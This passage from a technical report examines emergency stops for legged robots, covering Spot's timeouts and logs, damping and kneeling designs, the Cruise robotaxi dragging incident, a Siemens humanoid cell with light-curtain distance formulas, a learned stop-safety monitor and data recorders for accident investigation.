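or one every 2.8 hours. Each further second of timeout requires one more failure in a row and so makes false stops a hundred times rarer. It also lets the robot walk another 1.6 metres after a real loss of contact.

| Timeout | Failures in a row needed | Average time between false stops | Distance before reacting, at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 2 | 2.8 hours | 4.0 metres |
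| 3.5 seconds | 3 | 280 hours | 5.6 metres |
| 4.5 seconds | 4 | 28,000 hours | 7.2 metres |

On these figures, increasing the timeout from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds looks worthwhile, and a further increase to 4.5 makes little difference that an operator would notice. But the table overstates the benefit of waiting, because real radio failures come in bursts. A robot that walks behind a concrete wall may lose every message for ten seconds, and one more second of timeout won't prevent that stop. The longer timeout still lets the robot travel farther before it stops.

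False stops can also be dangerous. A robot that sits down on a staircase because of a brief radio fault may fall on someone below. Operators who are tired of interruptions may raise the timeout much too far. In the sample code for Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive* client, the client checks in every 3 seconds, and a policy turns the motors off after 30 seconds without a check-in. At top speed, a Spot could walk 48 metres in that time if nothing else stopped it. That might be acceptable in a fenced plant at night, but not in a corridor that people use.

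### What stays on after the cut, and what people can read

Another interface file from Boston Dynamics (2022) lists separate commands for switching off Spot's motors, its Wi-Fi radio, the ports that power added equipment, and the whole robot. After a motor cut, the computers, the radio and the equipment can all stay on. A blue light on the robot's back means that the computers are running and the motors are locked out.

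Boston Dynamics' *Electrical Interface* describes the same division in Spot's hardware, with one safety loop for motor power and another for power to added equipment. Breaking the motor loop disables every motor at once, so a standing Spot falls. Spot also has a lockout button that mechanically disconnects the motors, and software cannot override it. This button matters to anyone examining a stopped Spot, because the computer may still be running the program that caused the trouble.

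Some of the available information disappears quickly. Spot reports only current faults and those that cleared within the last 10 minutes, so an engineer who connects 15 minutes after a stop would miss a brief camera fault. Spot also creates a new map of nearby terrain for each request and does not store old maps in that service. A map requested after a collision therefore shows the ground as the robot perceives it at the time of the request.

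Other records last longer. Boston Dynamics' *Data Buffer Overview* describes a 60-gigabyte store on the robot's disk, which holds:

- events such as falls and lost connections
- the requests that programs sent to the robot and its responses, sometimes without their largest parts
- comments that operators typed, and data that other programs chose to record

An investigator could use these to work out which program ordered a movement, when contact failed and whether the robot fell. Each download covers at most an hour. When the store is full, the robot deletes the oldest files first, and authorised users can also delete data. If an operator types a comment, the robot keeps the internal logs from around that time for longer, so adding one soon after an accident is an easy way to protect evidence.

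Spot's owner cannot read its service logs, which describe the robot's internal systems. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, these logs stay encrypted until the company's technicians examine them. An outside investigator would need the company's help to read them, even if its software were under suspicion.

The user guide warns that if someone pulls out the battery too early, the computers shut down and may not save their logs. Boston Dynamics' *BDDF data format* describes a file format that keeps already written data recoverable after a power cut, but data still in volatile memory is lost. Plugging in the charging cable first prevents this loss because the cable powers the computers while someone changes the battery. The motors also will not turn on while the cable is connected, which makes it especially useful to an investigator.

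Before version 4.0.1 of Spot's software, two commands meant to shut down the whole robot could leave it switched on. One of them still turned off the motors, so a Spot could sit motionless while its computer kept running. An investigator might welcome the running computer, but someone who wanted the software to stop would have been misled.

### Limp, damped and supported legs

Kangaroo, a two-legged research robot from the Spanish company PAL Robotics, does not sit down before its emergency stop cuts power. *Emergency Halt Procedure*, part of its documentation, warns that the button cuts power to all motors, so the legs go limp and the robot collapses. Users must attach it to a safety crane or another support before they press the button. Nobody has time to do that in an emergency, so in practice the robot has to stay attached whenever it is running. This is reasonable in a laboratory but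 rules out most work elsewhere. One clear advantage of cutting power immediately is that it does not depend on the robot's balance or its perception of the room.

The RBQ, a four-legged robot from the South Korean company Rainbow Robotics, has a gentler option. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* explains that the button on its back puts every joint into a state called High Damping. The joints ignore movement commands and resist outside forces. In its simplest form, damping follows the rule

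torque = −c × joint speed

where *c* sets the strength of the resistance. A joint that isn't moving produces no torque, so damping cannot hold the robot up. It only makes the robot sink slowly. If the robot's weight applies 20 newton-metres to a knee and *c* is 20 newton-metres per radian per second, the knee folds at 1 radian per second, or about 57 degrees. These figures are invented, but at that rate the robot would take a second or two to reach the floor. A robot with limp legs falling half a metre would hit it after about a third of a second.

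Damping also needs far less information than sitting, because the controller uses only each joint's speed and doesn't have to plan a posture or find level ground. The robot could still come down on someone's foot, but slowly and without driving its joints toward a particular position.

The RBQ's physical button triggers the gentler stop, while a button in its app triggers the harsher one, which cuts power to all motors. Many people would expect the reverse. Rainbow Robotics tells users to allow up to about a metre of stopping distance on flat ground and more on slopes, and warns that the legs do not lock after the power is off, so the robot can still slide or roll.

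UBTECH, a Chinese company, avoids the fall by having the operator lift its Walker Tienkung humanoid off the ground before pressing the emergency stop. In UBTECH's *Shutdown Procedure*, the operator brings the robot to a standing posture, puts it into a "stiff stop" state, fixes it to a protective stand and lifts it. After pressing the emergency stop, the operator holds down the power button for 6 seconds and turns off the main switch.

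Pollen Robotics uses the opposite order for Reachy, whose owners shut down the computer before they press the emergency stop. Reachy stands on a wheeled base, so the order makes little difference to its balance. A humanoid standing on its own feet needs its computer until something else holds it up. However, UBTECH's procedure is for the end of a working day and does not help someone who has to stop a walking robot immediately.

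### Digit kneels before anyone presses a button

Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has a staged stop that gives it a fixed time to reach a safe posture. This time limit serves the same purpose as Spot's second timeout.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, can start to lower itself before anyone requests a stop. The robot uses cameras and an onboard Nvidia computer to watch for people (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close*). Depending on what it detects, it moves out of the way, stands still or sits. In Agility's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

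Fear has nothing to do with it. A kneeling robot has less far to fall if its power goes off. Take an invented 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres when it falls from standing. The energy released is

E = mgh = 70 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 480 joules

A fall from a kneeling position, with 0.3 metres left to drop, releases about 206 joules. If the robot kneels early, an emergency stop a moment later can also cut the power without causing a long fall.

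Kneeling helps only if the robot detects the person early enough. Someone who walks round a corner 3 metres away at 1.5 metres per second reaches the robot in 2 seconds. If the robot needs half a second to detect them and 2 seconds to kneel, it will still be moving when they arrive. Standing still might then be the better response. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, has said that the robot chooses between several responses depending on the kind of human presence it detects. A promotional video can't show how often it chooses correctly, or how often it kneels when nobody is there.

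This design, unlike a hard-wired button, relies partly on the cameras and the computer to protect people. If the system fails to detect someone, a heavy robot stays upright beside that person. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers robots of this kind, which need active balance. Certifying a stop that depends on balance is much harder than certifying a relay.

### The robotaxi that pulled over with a person underneath

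On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her beneath it. It then tried to reach a safer place by pulling over to the side of the road, and injured her by dragging her along.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The second movement covered about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the department's order.

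Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. They reported in January 2024 that the car moved the second time because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic. A camera on the left of the car showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs, but the software did not track them as part of a person. Cruise had already recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision.

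Pulling over is often a good response to a fault, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. However, a stopped car is already stable, and its brakes can hold it while the computer stays on and people look underneath. But Spot and Digit must lower themselves before they can safely lose motor power.

A rough calculation shows how sure the software ought to have been. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under the car, *H* the harm of driving over or dragging them, and *B* the expected harm of blocking the lane. If moving carries no other risk, it is the better choice only when

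p × H < B

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a few minutes, *p* must be below 1 in 10,000 before the car should move. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer locate her is far from that certain. The software needed to treat her disappearance as a reason to stay still, but it acted as though nobody was there.

Legged robots have similar gaps in what they detect. Spot's user guide warns that the robot may not avoid unstable objects less than 30 centimetres high, and gives human feet as an example. The guide's warning about unsafe places to sit concerns the terrain. If someone has fallen under a standing Spot, CUT drops the 32-kilogram robot on them, and SETTLE_THEN_CUT uses the powered legs to press the robot down on them. The controller's ordinary stop is probably better, because it makes Spot stand still with its motors on while somebody pulls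 the person out.

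## A Unitree G1 in a factory cell, where cutting power causes a fall

Spot and Digit lower themselves before they lose motor power. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens described a humanoid that stays standing when it stops and keeps its motors on throughout. The robot is a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree. It is 1.27 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, according to the *Unitree G1 User Manual* by MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor.

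The G1 already has its own emergency stop. An operator presses two buttons on the remote control, and the robot goes into damping mode and sinks slowly to the ground. In the current firmware, the buttons are L2 and B. In the older version, they are L1 and A, while L1 and B switch off all torque, so pressing B instead of A drops the robot.

A robot that sinks to the ground beside a conveyor may land on the machinery or on the person who caused the stop. Standing still avoids that, but the stop then depends on the robot's own software, which nobody has certified for safety.

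### From the light curtain to a standing robot

The Siemens cell measures about 3 by 1.5 metres. The G1 walks between two workstations along a conveyor, where it picks up and puts down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side. A light curtain is a row of parallel infrared beams between a sender and a receiver. SICK's *deTec2 Core IP69K* (2022), the manual for a model closely related to the one in this cell, states that the curtain signals a stop when something completely blocks one or more beams.

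A stop in the cell works as follows:

1. A person or the robot breaks a beam, or someone presses the emergency stop button.
2. An input module passes the signal to a safety controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults.
3. The safety controller sends a stop message by radio.
4. A program on the robot receives the message and orders the walking controller to halt.
5. The G1 finishes its step if it has to, then stands still and keeps its balance.

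The robot stays stopped until someone clears the open side or releases the button, and then confirms the restart at the operator's panel.

The radio messages use PROFIsafe, a protocol designed for networks that may lose or corrupt data. Each message carries a sequence number and a checksum, and the receiver runs a timer called a watchdog. If no valid message arrives before the timer runs out, the robot halts, so a lost connection has the same effect as a stop command.

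Nothing in this chain cuts the motors' power. In the factory circuit that Siemens publishes as a reference, two contactors cut the power, and engineers can calculate how often they will fail. In the G1's cell, the walking controller takes their place, and its failure rate is unknown. Machinery standards are based on the assumption that a machine is safe without power, but a humanoid falls over, a problem Ding and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap". The program that receives the stop message has no safety rating either, because it runs on an ordinary computer inside the robot.

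Spot has a second timeout that cuts motor power even if the robot hasn't finished sitting, but Ding and colleagues describe nothing similar for the G1. If the G1's walking controller failed to act on the message, the robot could keep walking until someone used the remote control. A designer could make the robot switch to damping if it is still moving after, say, a second and a half. It might then fall on someone, but letting it keep walking towards a person after a stop command is probably worse.

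The light curtain is a weak point in the equipment outside the robot. Ding and colleagues describe that part of the chain as capable of performance level e, the highest grade. However, SICK's data sheet, *C2C-SA10530A10000* (2025), rates the curtain in their parts list at level c, two steps lower. SICK also states that curtains of this type may protect machines only up to that level. The curtain therefore limits the grade of the stop that Ding and colleagues treat as the cell's main protection. It would be easy to replace with a similar SICK curtain rated at level e. The emergency stop button has a separate path, so this limit does not affect it.

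The stop is also hard to classify. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken it to category 1, a controlled stop followed by a power cut, but leave open whether the power ever goes off. If the motors hold the robot up throughout the stop, category 2 fits better, but Werner and colleagues do not allow category 2 for an emergency stop. One solution would be for the light curtain to trigger the standing halt and for the emergency stop button to make the robot sit or kneel before its motors lose power.

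### Why standing still takes power and software

A G1 needs torque from its hip, knee and ankle motors to stand, so MYBOTSHOP tells owners to shut the robot down while it sits on a chair or hangs from a frame. The company advises against shutting it down while it stands, because it loses its balance and helpers have to lower it by hand. AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide*, for another humanoid, recommends at least two operators, who hold the robot by a handle on its back or brace it against a chair before they switch off the torque.

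A rough calculation shows why the fall matters. If a rigid pole of height *L* tips over from upright, its top hits the ground at a speed of

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.27) ≈ 6.1 metres per second

or about 22 kilometres per hour. A limp robot folds as it falls, so its head would probably land more slowly, but it still brings down 35 kilograms of metal and plastic. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that cutting the power to a walking humanoid can make a dangerous situation worse, because the robot can no longer catch itself. Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, a company that works on robot safety, and so has a commercial interest in alternatives. The physics supports him all the same.

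If the motors held every joint rigid, the robot would stay up for as long as its centre of mass stayed above its feet. Suppose the centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the floor and the feet extend 0.1 metres in front of it. The robot then tips over if it leans forward by more than about 8 degrees, which a firm push could cause.

To stay standing after the push, the robot has to shift its weight or take a step, which requires software that constantly reads the sensors and corrects the joints. China's first national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027. They require a robot to update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the centre that led the drafting of the motion requirements,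 told the newspaper that a robot below 200 updates a second can barely move.

Stopping in the middle of a walk is harder than standing. Researchers on balance use the term "capture point" for the spot where a robot would have to put its foot in order to come to rest. In a simple model that treats the robot as a mass at height *h* on a weightless leg, moving at speed *v*, this point lies ahead of the centre of mass by

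distance = v × √(h / g)

With *h* at 0.7 metres, the distance is 0.13 metres at a speed of 0.5 metres per second and 0.27 metres at 1 metre per second. If both feet are on the ground and the area they span includes the capture point, the robot can stop where it is. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put it down in the right place before stopping, because it would topple if it froze on the other foot. How soon the robot stops after someone presses the button therefore depends on which part of a step it is in.

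Braking harder would help on a bolted-down factory arm, but it doesn't always help on a humanoid either. Ding and colleagues point out that stopping too abruptly can make a humanoid fall by disturbing its balance more than its controller can correct. The robot should therefore stop as quickly as it can while still being able to recover its balance.

As long as the robot remains standing after the stop, a software fault, a failed sensor, a motor at its torque limit or a hard push could still make it fall. Until someone can measure how often balance fails, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the walking speed and the number of stops, and using physical safeguards against falls.

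### Most of the delay is in the robot's legs

Ding and colleagues list how long each stage of the stop takes and where each figure comes from.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller completes a program cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Radio message arrives | 30–39 ms | Measured |
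| Watchdog runs out if no message arrives | Up to 192 ms | Configured |
| Robot processes the message | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measured on video |

With a working radio link, the longest times add up to

11 + 10 + 40 + 39 + 20 + 1,000 = 1,120 ms

or about 1.1 seconds, the worst case that Ding and colleagues give. The equipment outside the robot accounts for only 100 milliseconds of it. Making all that equipment twice as fast would save a twentieth of a second, while a walking controller that always stopped within half a second would nearly halve the total.

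The worst case is longer than 1.1 seconds, because that figure assumes the radio message gets through. If the link fails at the moment someone breaks the beam, the robot detects the failure only when the watchdog times out. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the watchdog sets the limit a certifier could rely on. Replacing the 39 milliseconds with the watchdog's 192 raises the total to about 1.27 seconds.

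The watchdog time can be this short because the G1 stays within range of a single radio access point. A robot that roamed a whole factory would switch between access points, and each switch could delay messages, so its owner would have to accept a longer watchdog time or more false stops.

### Twelve interrupted connections

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the safety controller and the robot lose contact. In separate trials, they switched off the access point, disconnected the antenna, unplugged the wired network connection, and stopped the safety controller's processor, three times each. The G1 came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials and never fell.

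This is good evidence that the watchdog works, since four different failures all had the intended effect. It is much weaker evidence of how often the robot would fall. If the true chance of a fall were 22% per stop, twelve stops in a row without a fall would still happen about 5% of the time. A factory that stopped its robot every day would need far more trials. Ding and colleagues also don't report how many of the twelve interruptions came while the robot was on one foot, which they identify as the harder case.

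The slowest trial took 1.3 seconds, slightly longer than the 1.19 seconds expected from a full watchdog delay of 192 milliseconds plus the longest measured stop of 1 second. Processing and rounding may explain the difference, but it still suggests that 1 second is a poor choice for a firm upper limit on the time the robot needs to stop.

The test plan was much larger than the published results. It called for 20 to 30 trials of each scenario, or at least 10 if resources were short. The scenarios included people crossing the light curtain while the robot walked, picked up the cube or put it down, and presses of the emergency stop button while it walked or handled the cube. Ding and colleagues publish no separate results for any of these. They leave four other measurements to a later study:

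- how often the robot stops without good reason
- how reliably it restarts after repeated stops
- how many lost messages the watchdog can tolerate
- how the stopping distance changes with walking speed

The missing stopping distances matter most, because the builder of a cell needs them to decide how far away people must stay.

### How far away the light curtain must be

A light curtain protects people only if the machine stops before they can reach it. The standard ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard. Ding and colleagues use this version of its formula:

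S = K × T + C

*S* is the distance in millimetres. *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres per second for walking. *T* is the time from breaking the beam to the end of the dangerous movement. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach through the curtain before the curtain detects it. It depends on the smallest object the curtain can reliably detect, whose size is *d*:

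C = 8 × (d − 14)

The curtain in the Siemens cell detects objects of 30 millimetres, so *C* is 128 millimetres. With *T* at 1.1 seconds,

S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 mm

or about 1.9 metres. With the watchdog delay included, *T* is 1.27 seconds and *S* is about 2.2 metres. Both distances are greater than the short side of the cell. If the robot can walk right up to the open side, the curtain has to stand about 2 metres outside it, and the safety zone takes up more floor than the work does.

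That calculation treats the hazard as fixed, but a G1 can walk towards the person. The 2024 edition of the standard covers this case. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the newer formula, which adds one term for the hazard's own movement and another for factors such as measurement error. Suppose the robot keeps walking for 0.27 seconds and then slows evenly to a halt over 1 second. It advances by

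v × (0.27 + 0.5)

metres, where *v* is its walking speed in metres per second. The table below adds this to the distance for a fixed hazard, keeps the 128 millimetres for reach and leaves out measurement error.

| Robot's speed towards the curtain | Robot's advance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 metres |
| 0.5 m/s, the limit that China's new standards advise near people | 0.4 metres | 2.5 metres |
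| 2 m/s, the G1's top speed | 1.5 metres | 3.7 metres |

Limiting the robot's speed therefore saves more than a metre of floor. Ding and colleagues limit the speed and restrict the points the robot may walk to, but they don't publish a speed. Pilz says that a measured *T* should be the highest of ten measurements. For a G1, several of those ten stops would have to occur while the robot is on one foot, or the result would be too low.

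The formula also assumes that a person can safely walk up to a machine once it has stopped. A stopped G1 can still fall, and its head could land more than a metre from its feet. The standard's scope excludes gravity falls. A builder could meet the required distance and still have someone standing next to the robot when it topples. Protecting that person would take a support frame, a barrier around the stopped robot or a rule that nobody approaches until it has sat down.

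Bivans argues that light curtains are impractical for robots that move around a whole factory. The Siemens cell avoids that problem by keeping the robot in one small area, which gives up much of the advantage of legs.

### Predicting whether a stop would succeed

A stop can succeed at one moment and fail at the next, so it would be useful to predict the outcome. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, trained a neural network to do this in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. Three of them also wrote the later paper on the cell. Their robot, again a G1, took an object from a cart on a conveyor, carried it to another place and released it.

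When a stop begins, a fallback controller takes over and tries to bring the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. Sun and colleagues define the success probability of a stop that begins in state *x* as

V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the final stance within a time limit, and stays safe throughout | the stop begins in *x*)

The state includes the robot's posture and movement. Staying safe means the robot doesn't fall, hit anything it shouldn't or exceed its joint limits. If 8 out of 10 stops from the same state would succeed, *V* is 0.8. The probability depends on both the state and the fallback controller, so a better controller could succeed from states where this one fails.

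Engineers can't measure *V* directly on a real robot, because each failed attempt could damage it and they can't put it back into the exact middle of a step to try again. Sun and colleagues therefore used a simulator. They recorded states from normal work, placed the simulated robot in each one, ran the fallback controller and labelled the state safe or unsafe according to the outcome. For tests on the real robot, they used an augmented-reality headset to project a virtual workplace around it, so that any collision would be with a virtual conveyor.

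Most states got a single simulated attempt, so their labels are 1 or 0 and never 0.8. Training can still recover the probability if the data include many similar states. The network receives a penalty for each wrong prediction, and for states with a true success rate *V* the average penalty for predicting *p* is

−[V × ln p + (1 − V) × ln(1 − p)]

which is smallest when *p* equals *V*. Sun and colleagues also weight the two kinds of example differently, however, because safe states are more common. If an unsafe example counts double, the best prediction for a state with a true success rate of 0.8 becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. The network's output is therefore better read as a score than as a literal probability.

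### Choosing which states to simulate

Simulating a whole stop for every recorded state would waste effort, since most moments of normal walking are easy to stop from. Sun and colleagues use importance sampling, which concentrates the simulations where the network makes mistakes:

1. They record three runs of the task, simulate stops at regular intervals and train a first version of the network.
2. They test it on a separate set of labelled states and find the kinds of state where its errors are largest.
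3. They record three more runs. Along each run, they simulate stops at short intervals in those difficult parts and at long intervals elsewhere.
4. They retrain the network on all the data and repeat the process.

Some simulations still go to the easy parts, so the network does not lose touch with ordinary walking.

| Method | Runs recorded | Simulated stops | Unsafe states identified | Safe states identified |
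|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Regular intervals, similar number of stops | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Regular intervals, same number of runs | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |

With about the same number of simulated stops, importance sampling found nearly 10 percentage points more of the unsafe states. Part of that gain probably came from more varied training data, because its network trained on 54 runs and the other on 30. In the cleaner comparison, with equal numbers of runs, importance sampling did slightly worse but used 42% fewer simulations. However, simulated stops take little effort compared with recording runs on a real robot, and the method does not reduce the number of recorded runs needed.

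### How well the monitor did on the G1

Sun and colleagues then tested the network on five runs of the real robot that were not in its training data. It correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. They prefer this cautious balance because a missed unsafe state can destroy the robot, while a false alarm only interrupts it.

But false alarms would be frequent. If about 35% of the states were unsafe, as in the training data from the real robot, the monitor would raise an alarm in

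0.35 × 0.941 + 0.65 × 0.30 ≈ 0.52

or 52% of all states, and more than a third of those alarms would be false. Five runs are also a small test. Each contains many recorded states, but neighbouring ones are nearly identical, so the accuracy on a sixth run could differ noticeably. And although the states came from a real robot, the method for labelling them was to replay them in the simulator. The 94.1% therefore appears to measure how well the network predicts simulated stops from real starting positions.

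Sun and colleagues report that unsafe stops typically happened when the robot's legs stayed still and its upper body hit something, so most were not falls. The fallback controller has no information about the conveyor, so it moves the arms to their set position even if the conveyor is in the way. The network learned mainly to recognise when the robot was reaching over the equipment.

That distinction matters when the floor changes. When Sun and colleagues varied the simulated robot's joint damping and motor settings, the share of unsafe states that the network identified stayed close to 88.8%. When they increased ground friction beyond the range used in training, the share dropped to 74.7%. Falls also became more common, because the feet could no longer slip slightly and the abrupt stop tipped the robot over the edges of its feet. A factory that changed its floor coating would have to test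 the monitor again.

Sun and colleagues also want the monitor to trigger a stop automatically when the predicted chance of stopping safely drops below a threshold. This works if the chance declines gradually, because the robot can still stop safely just below the threshold. In their task, though, a stop was almost certain either to succeed or to fail. As the arm moves over the conveyor, a stop quickly goes from safe to unsafe, so by the time the monitor triggers one, it may already be bound to fail. The robot also has to reach over the conveyor to do its job, so the monitor would interrupt almost every pick.

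Improving the fallback controller looks more promising. The controller could pull the arm back the way it came, or leave it where it is. Sun and colleagues suggest using the monitor's results to refine the controller, and adding a recovery movement for states from which a stop would fail.

### Does 99% accuracy meet safety integrity level 2?

Sun and colleagues claim that the monitor can meet safety integrity level 2, the second-highest level for machinery, because it can identify more than 99% of unsafe states. The 99% figure comes from simulations in which they varied the alarm threshold, *α*.

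| *α* | Unsafe states identified | Safe states identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% |

When the monitor exceeds 99%, it wrongly raises the alarm in 38% of safe states. If 30% of the robot's states are unsafe, the alarm would be on about 56% of the time.

These results contradict the paper's formula. Under the formula, a state is safe when its predicted success is at least *α*, so lowering *α* should classify more states as safe and make the monitor less cautious. In the table, lowering *α* makes the monitor more cautious. The network's output probably measures danger, because in the paper's plot of a full run, negative scores mean safe and positive scores mean unsafe. An engineer who followed the formula and chose a high threshold for safety could end up with the least cautious setting.

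Even with the right threshold, accuracy doesn't measure safety integrity. For a function that works continuously, safety integrity level 2 requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and the share of states classified correctly doesn't give an hourly failure rate. The 99% may come from a separate rule that allows functions that operate at most once a year to fail in up to 1% of demands. That rule doesn't apply to a monitor that checks a walking robot many times a second.

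An example with partly invented figures shows how large the gap could be. Suppose someone demands a stop once every 100 hours, 30% of the robot's states are unsafe, and the monitor misses 0.62% of those. Suppose also, generously, that a correct warning always prevents harm. The rate of dangerous failures is then

0.01 × 0.30 × 0.0062 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is about 19 times the limit. This counts only the network's mistakes in simulation and leaves out crashed software, broken sensors and unfamiliar floors. An assessor would also want to know how the system detects its own faults, which no accuracy figure can show.

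The later Siemens paper is more cautious. Ding and colleagues write that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide the failure rates and fault detection that certification requires. Their reading of the evidence is the better one, and it carries some weight because three of them also made the original claim.

### Inspecting a robot that is still balancing

A standing G1 needs its computer to keep its balance, so anyone investigating why the robot stopped can count on the computer still running, with its volatile memory intact.

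Investigators often prefer to freeze a computer before copying its memory, so that the contents don't change halfway through. They can't freeze the balance software, because the motors would stop receiving corrections. At 200 updates per second, even a copying program that held up the processor for a tenth of a second would make the software miss 20 updates, and the robot might not recover from a push during that time.

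The G1 has two onboard computers, according to MYBOTSHOP, which eases this problem a little. One runs Unitree's motion control program and is closed to the robot's owner. The other, with 16 gigabytes of memory and 2 terabytes of storage, runs the owner's software, and an engineer can log in to it over a network. If the robot is using Unitree's walking controller, an engineer could probably copy data from the second computer while the first keeps the robot standing. If the owner has installed a different walking controller on the second computer, freezing that computer would also make the robot fall. In either case, the engineer can't freeze the program that controls the robot's balance without making the robot fall.

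Somebody first has to support or lower the G1, either by hanging it from a frame by its shoulder fittings or by holding its shoulders and having it sit on a chair. Both require people to walk up to a robot that could still fall, so a cell for humanoids should have a hoist or a chair within reach. Once the robot is secure, they can put its joints into damping mode, and the balance software no longer has to hold it up. In MYBOTSHOP's shutdown procedure, the owner then holds down the battery switch for more than two seconds. An investigator should wait until the copying is finished before doing this, because it turns off the computers along with the motors.

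## A simulated exoskeleton accident and what its data recorder showed

Investigators can learn from a stopped robot's computer only if it has stayed on and nobody has altered what it holds. With a separate data recorder, they would not depend on either condition. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), a paper by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposes that robots carry an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. They call it an ethical black box because they think it irresponsible to put robots among people without one. In a blog post of the same title, Winfield (2017) writes that investigating robot accidents properly will be impossible without such recorders. In 2024, a team that included both of them tried out a recorder by staging an accident with an exoskeleton, a powered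 frame that a person wears.

### What the draft standard records

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a first draft of an open standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. One record identifies the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it, and another gives the number and dates of the stored records. All the others describe the robot's behaviour. Each record has a date, a time and a checksum, which is a short code computed from the record's contents and used to detect errors. The records are plain text, with images and sound written as hexadecimal digits, so investigators can read most of the data without the maker's software.

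| What the recorder stores | Form | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded and actual position of each actuator | Actuator number and value | Every 2 seconds |
| Short-range sensors, such as infrared | Sensor number and value | Every 2 seconds |
| Camera images | JPEG | Every 10 seconds or less often |
| Users' commands and the robot's replies | Text | Whenever they occur |
| The robot's decisions | Four-digit code, with a reason in words if there is one | Not specified |

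The draft includes a sample record from a small wheeled robot. One infrared sensor has a higher reading than the others, the decision code comes with the reason "obstacle detected", and the two wheel angles have opposite signs because the robot is turning left. An investigator can follow the event from the sensor through the decision to the wheels. For Pepper, a humanoid that responds to speech, *Robot Accident Investigation* recommends storing both the sound from the microphones and the text that the speech recogniser produced, so that an investigator could tell whether the robot had misheard a command.

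Storing commanded and actual positions separately is especially useful after an emergency stop. If an arm sags because its motors have lost power, its actual angle changes while the commanded angle stays the same. If the software moves the arm, the commanded angle changes first.

But the draft makes every field in these records optional except the date, the time and some bookkeeping. The suggested recording frequency is also too low for accidents. The Unitree G1 in the Siemens cell stops in about 1.1 seconds, so an entire emergency stop could happen between two records.

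### How the draft protects the data

Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues acknowledge an exception, because they want robots to use the recorder to answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?", and a robot would have to read its own records to do so.

The checksum protects against damage but not tampering, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic function and anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum to match. The draft also specifies a 64-bit result but leaves room for only 32 bits. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents that run as software, warns that without cryptographic protection a tampered record looks exactly like a genuine one. A digital signature on each record would solve this, provided the robot's operator did not hold the signing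 key.

*Robot Accident Investigation* envisages a rugged, secure recorder that survives accidents, but the draft standard covers only the data and their format, not the hardware. Winfield calls the draft incomplete for this reason in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The draft also has no rules on privacy, although its optional fields include camera images and sound from people's homes. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already listed privacy as a question such recorders would raise, along with what to record, how often and over what period.

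### Paul, Mike and the falling box

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, held at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. The exoskeleton, from the company Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kilograms. Its motors bend and straighten the elbows to help the wearer lift up to 6 kilograms. Sensors on the upper arms measure the muscles' electrical activity, which the controller uses to time the movements.

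The recorder saved 12 values once a second. Six covered the muscles: four sensor readings and two controller decisions, one for each elbow. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A small processor in the exoskeleton sent the values by Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored them.

Student volunteers played five parts:

- Paul, a warehouse worker who wears the exoskeleton
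- Mike, his co-worker and supervisor
- a second supervisor
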